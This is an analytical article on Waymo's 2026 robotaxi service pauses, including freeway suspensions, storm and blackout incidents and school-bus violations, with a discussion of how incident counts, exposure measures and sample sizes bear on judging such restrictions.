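Motorway restrictions leave the rest of the service running but make some trips much less attractive. SFist's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Freeway Service After Weird Construction Zone Incident Goes Viral* (2026) reported that Bay Area passengers could not take a motorway route to San Francisco's airport over a holiday weekend in May. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reported that longer routes on ordinary streets can change the price of a ride compared with Uber or Lyft. In WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless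 taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Koopman approved of California's motorway ban but called airport trips "a huge fraction of the value they can unlock".

Slower routes may affect safety too. If 100,000 airport trips each covered 14 miles on ordinary streets instead of 13 by motorway, they would produce about 0.94 injury crashes at Waymo's rate of 0.67 per million miles. The motorway routes would produce fewer if their rate were below 0.72 per million miles. Waymo has published no separate motorway rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether the ban reduces or increases the number of injury crashes. Even if it increases them, the ban could still reduce total harm, because one high-speed collision with a road crew could do more harm than several minor crashes on city streets.

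Some of the burden falls on people who never use the service. A fleet that pauses after trouble starts may block roads while its cars return to the depot or wait for a tow truck. In the November flood, a disabled Waymo car obstructed part of Bayshore Boulevard, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. Bryant Walker Smith argues that emergency workers in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are "effectively subsidizing" automated driving by doing work for it. During the blackout, for example, San Francisco's dispatchers spent two and a half hours calling Waymo.

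Pauses also slow learning. Waymo began carrying passengers on motorways in November 2025. It stopped offering those trips in May 2026, resumed them in late July and stopped again on 11 November. In San Antonio, it paused the service after passengers had used it for only about two months. That pause lasted until September, apart from a possible brief return in May.

Testing with specialists behind the wheel recovers part of this lost experience. It is especially useful for checking whether a car recognises water or cones, but less so for learning how passengers react, how well remote assistants cope with a large fleet and whether staff can recover an empty car. Winter presents the same difficulty. Waymo started service in Denver in September 2026 but was still testing its cars in snow two months later, the Los Angeles Times reported.

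### The dispute over pauses

Waymo presents its pauses as evidence of good judgement. "Operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads," it said before the Thanksgiving storms, adding that its pause would help keep routes clear for emergency crews. Human drivers often continue in conditions they cannot handle, so a company's ability to withdraw 1,000 cars with one decision is a real advantage. This defence is strongest for the Thanksgiving pause, because Waymo acted before any car was in trouble.

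Critics argue that many of these hazards were foreseeable and that the public should not have to discover them for the company. Missy Cummings told Axios that the problem in the blackout "should have been so, so obvious", and Koopman suggested mock disaster drills with city officials at Waymo's test sites. Smith points out that in late 2024, a year before the blackout, a federal advisory committee had recommended planning for emergencies. He and the law professor Matthew Wansley had also called for plans that covered lost communications and overwhelmed remote assistants.

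The school-bus case supports this criticism more directly. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana called the Atlanta violation an "edge case" in late 2025. The combination of circumstances that caused a car's software to register it as blocking the bus may be uncommon. But the required behaviour is simple, school buses are familiar, and replaying ordinary school-bus stops with the August software might have caught the mistake.

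An operator that foresees a hazard may still not foresee every way its system can fail in it. Critics can reasonably expect the operator to test obvious variations, such as hundreds of cars requesting help at once, but not to predict every arrangement of cones. An operator can therefore be right to pause service during an event and still have failed to test for it properly beforehand.

The opposite concern is that excessive restrictions send passengers back to human drivers, who crash more often. Waymo's safety figures support this, and NPR noted that analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI also found Waymo's cars safer than human drivers. The concern is strongest when a pause lasts for months in good weather. During a few hours of severe weather, some passengers may not travel at all. Before the Thanksgiving storms, San Francisco officials had asked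 people to avoid non-essential travel, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area ahead of stormy Thanksgiving* (2026).

The argument also doesn't justify every refusal to restrict. In the Austin dispute, Waymo's chief safety officer said the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. That may be an easy standard to meet, given the five drivers who passed the bus on 12 January. A child crossing the road still depends on every driver stopping, and Waymo could have made its cars better at stopping for school buses without sending any passengers to another taxi company.

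### What incident counts can show

Incident counts mean little without a measure of exposure, or how often the cars met the relevant conditions. Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added vehicles, but its crash rate per million miles was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). If the cars had driven four times as far, for example, three times as many accidents would mean a 25% lower rate.

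An exposure figure also has to measure exposure to the same hazard as the failures. In May 2026, Waymo said its cars navigated construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. At that rate, they would have done so about 380,000 times over the 38 days of the spring motorway entries, and the 13 entries would amount to one in 29,000. But Waymo's figure does not separate motorways from city streets. If only 1% of those construction zones were on motorways, the rate would be about one in 290. The difference is large enough to change any judgement about whether the cars were ready to drive through construction zones on motorways.

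The 13 spring entries also fell on only three dates, so a change in the total could easily be due to chance or to where road crews were working.

Cars can't fail on roads where service is completely paused, so a pause without incidents doesn't show that they would have failed otherwise. Partial restrictions are also hard to judge, because operators use them when danger is highest. For example, a fleet might have a 10% chance of trouble in an ordinary storm and a 60% chance in a severe one. If the operator restricts service only in severe storms, and this halves the risk to 30%, a simple comparison would show trouble in 30% of restricted storms and 10% of unrestricted ones, as if the restriction had tripled the risk.

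A fair comparison needs similar storms with and without the restriction, and many of them. Let p₁ be the chance that at least one car gets stuck in a severe storm without the restriction, and p₂ the chance with it. A standard approximation for the number of storms needed in each group is:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of finding one that does not exist. If the restriction halves the chance from 50% to 25%, n is about 55, so the comparison needs 110 storms. A city with three severe storms a year would take almost 37 years to reach that number. Ten such cities would take under four years if their storms were independent and the operator kept the same software and rules throughout, which is unlikely.

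Operators could get useful evidence sooner by recording how their cars behave before anything goes wrong. During a pause, a few cars with specialists at the wheel could approach shallow, controlled water or pass real roadworks, and the company could count how often the specialists had to intervene. If it published those counts with the number of encounters, outsiders could compare successive versions of the software. To assess restrictions on the full fleet, outsiders would also need the number of cars on the road, the miles driven in heavy rain, and the time and length of every stop.
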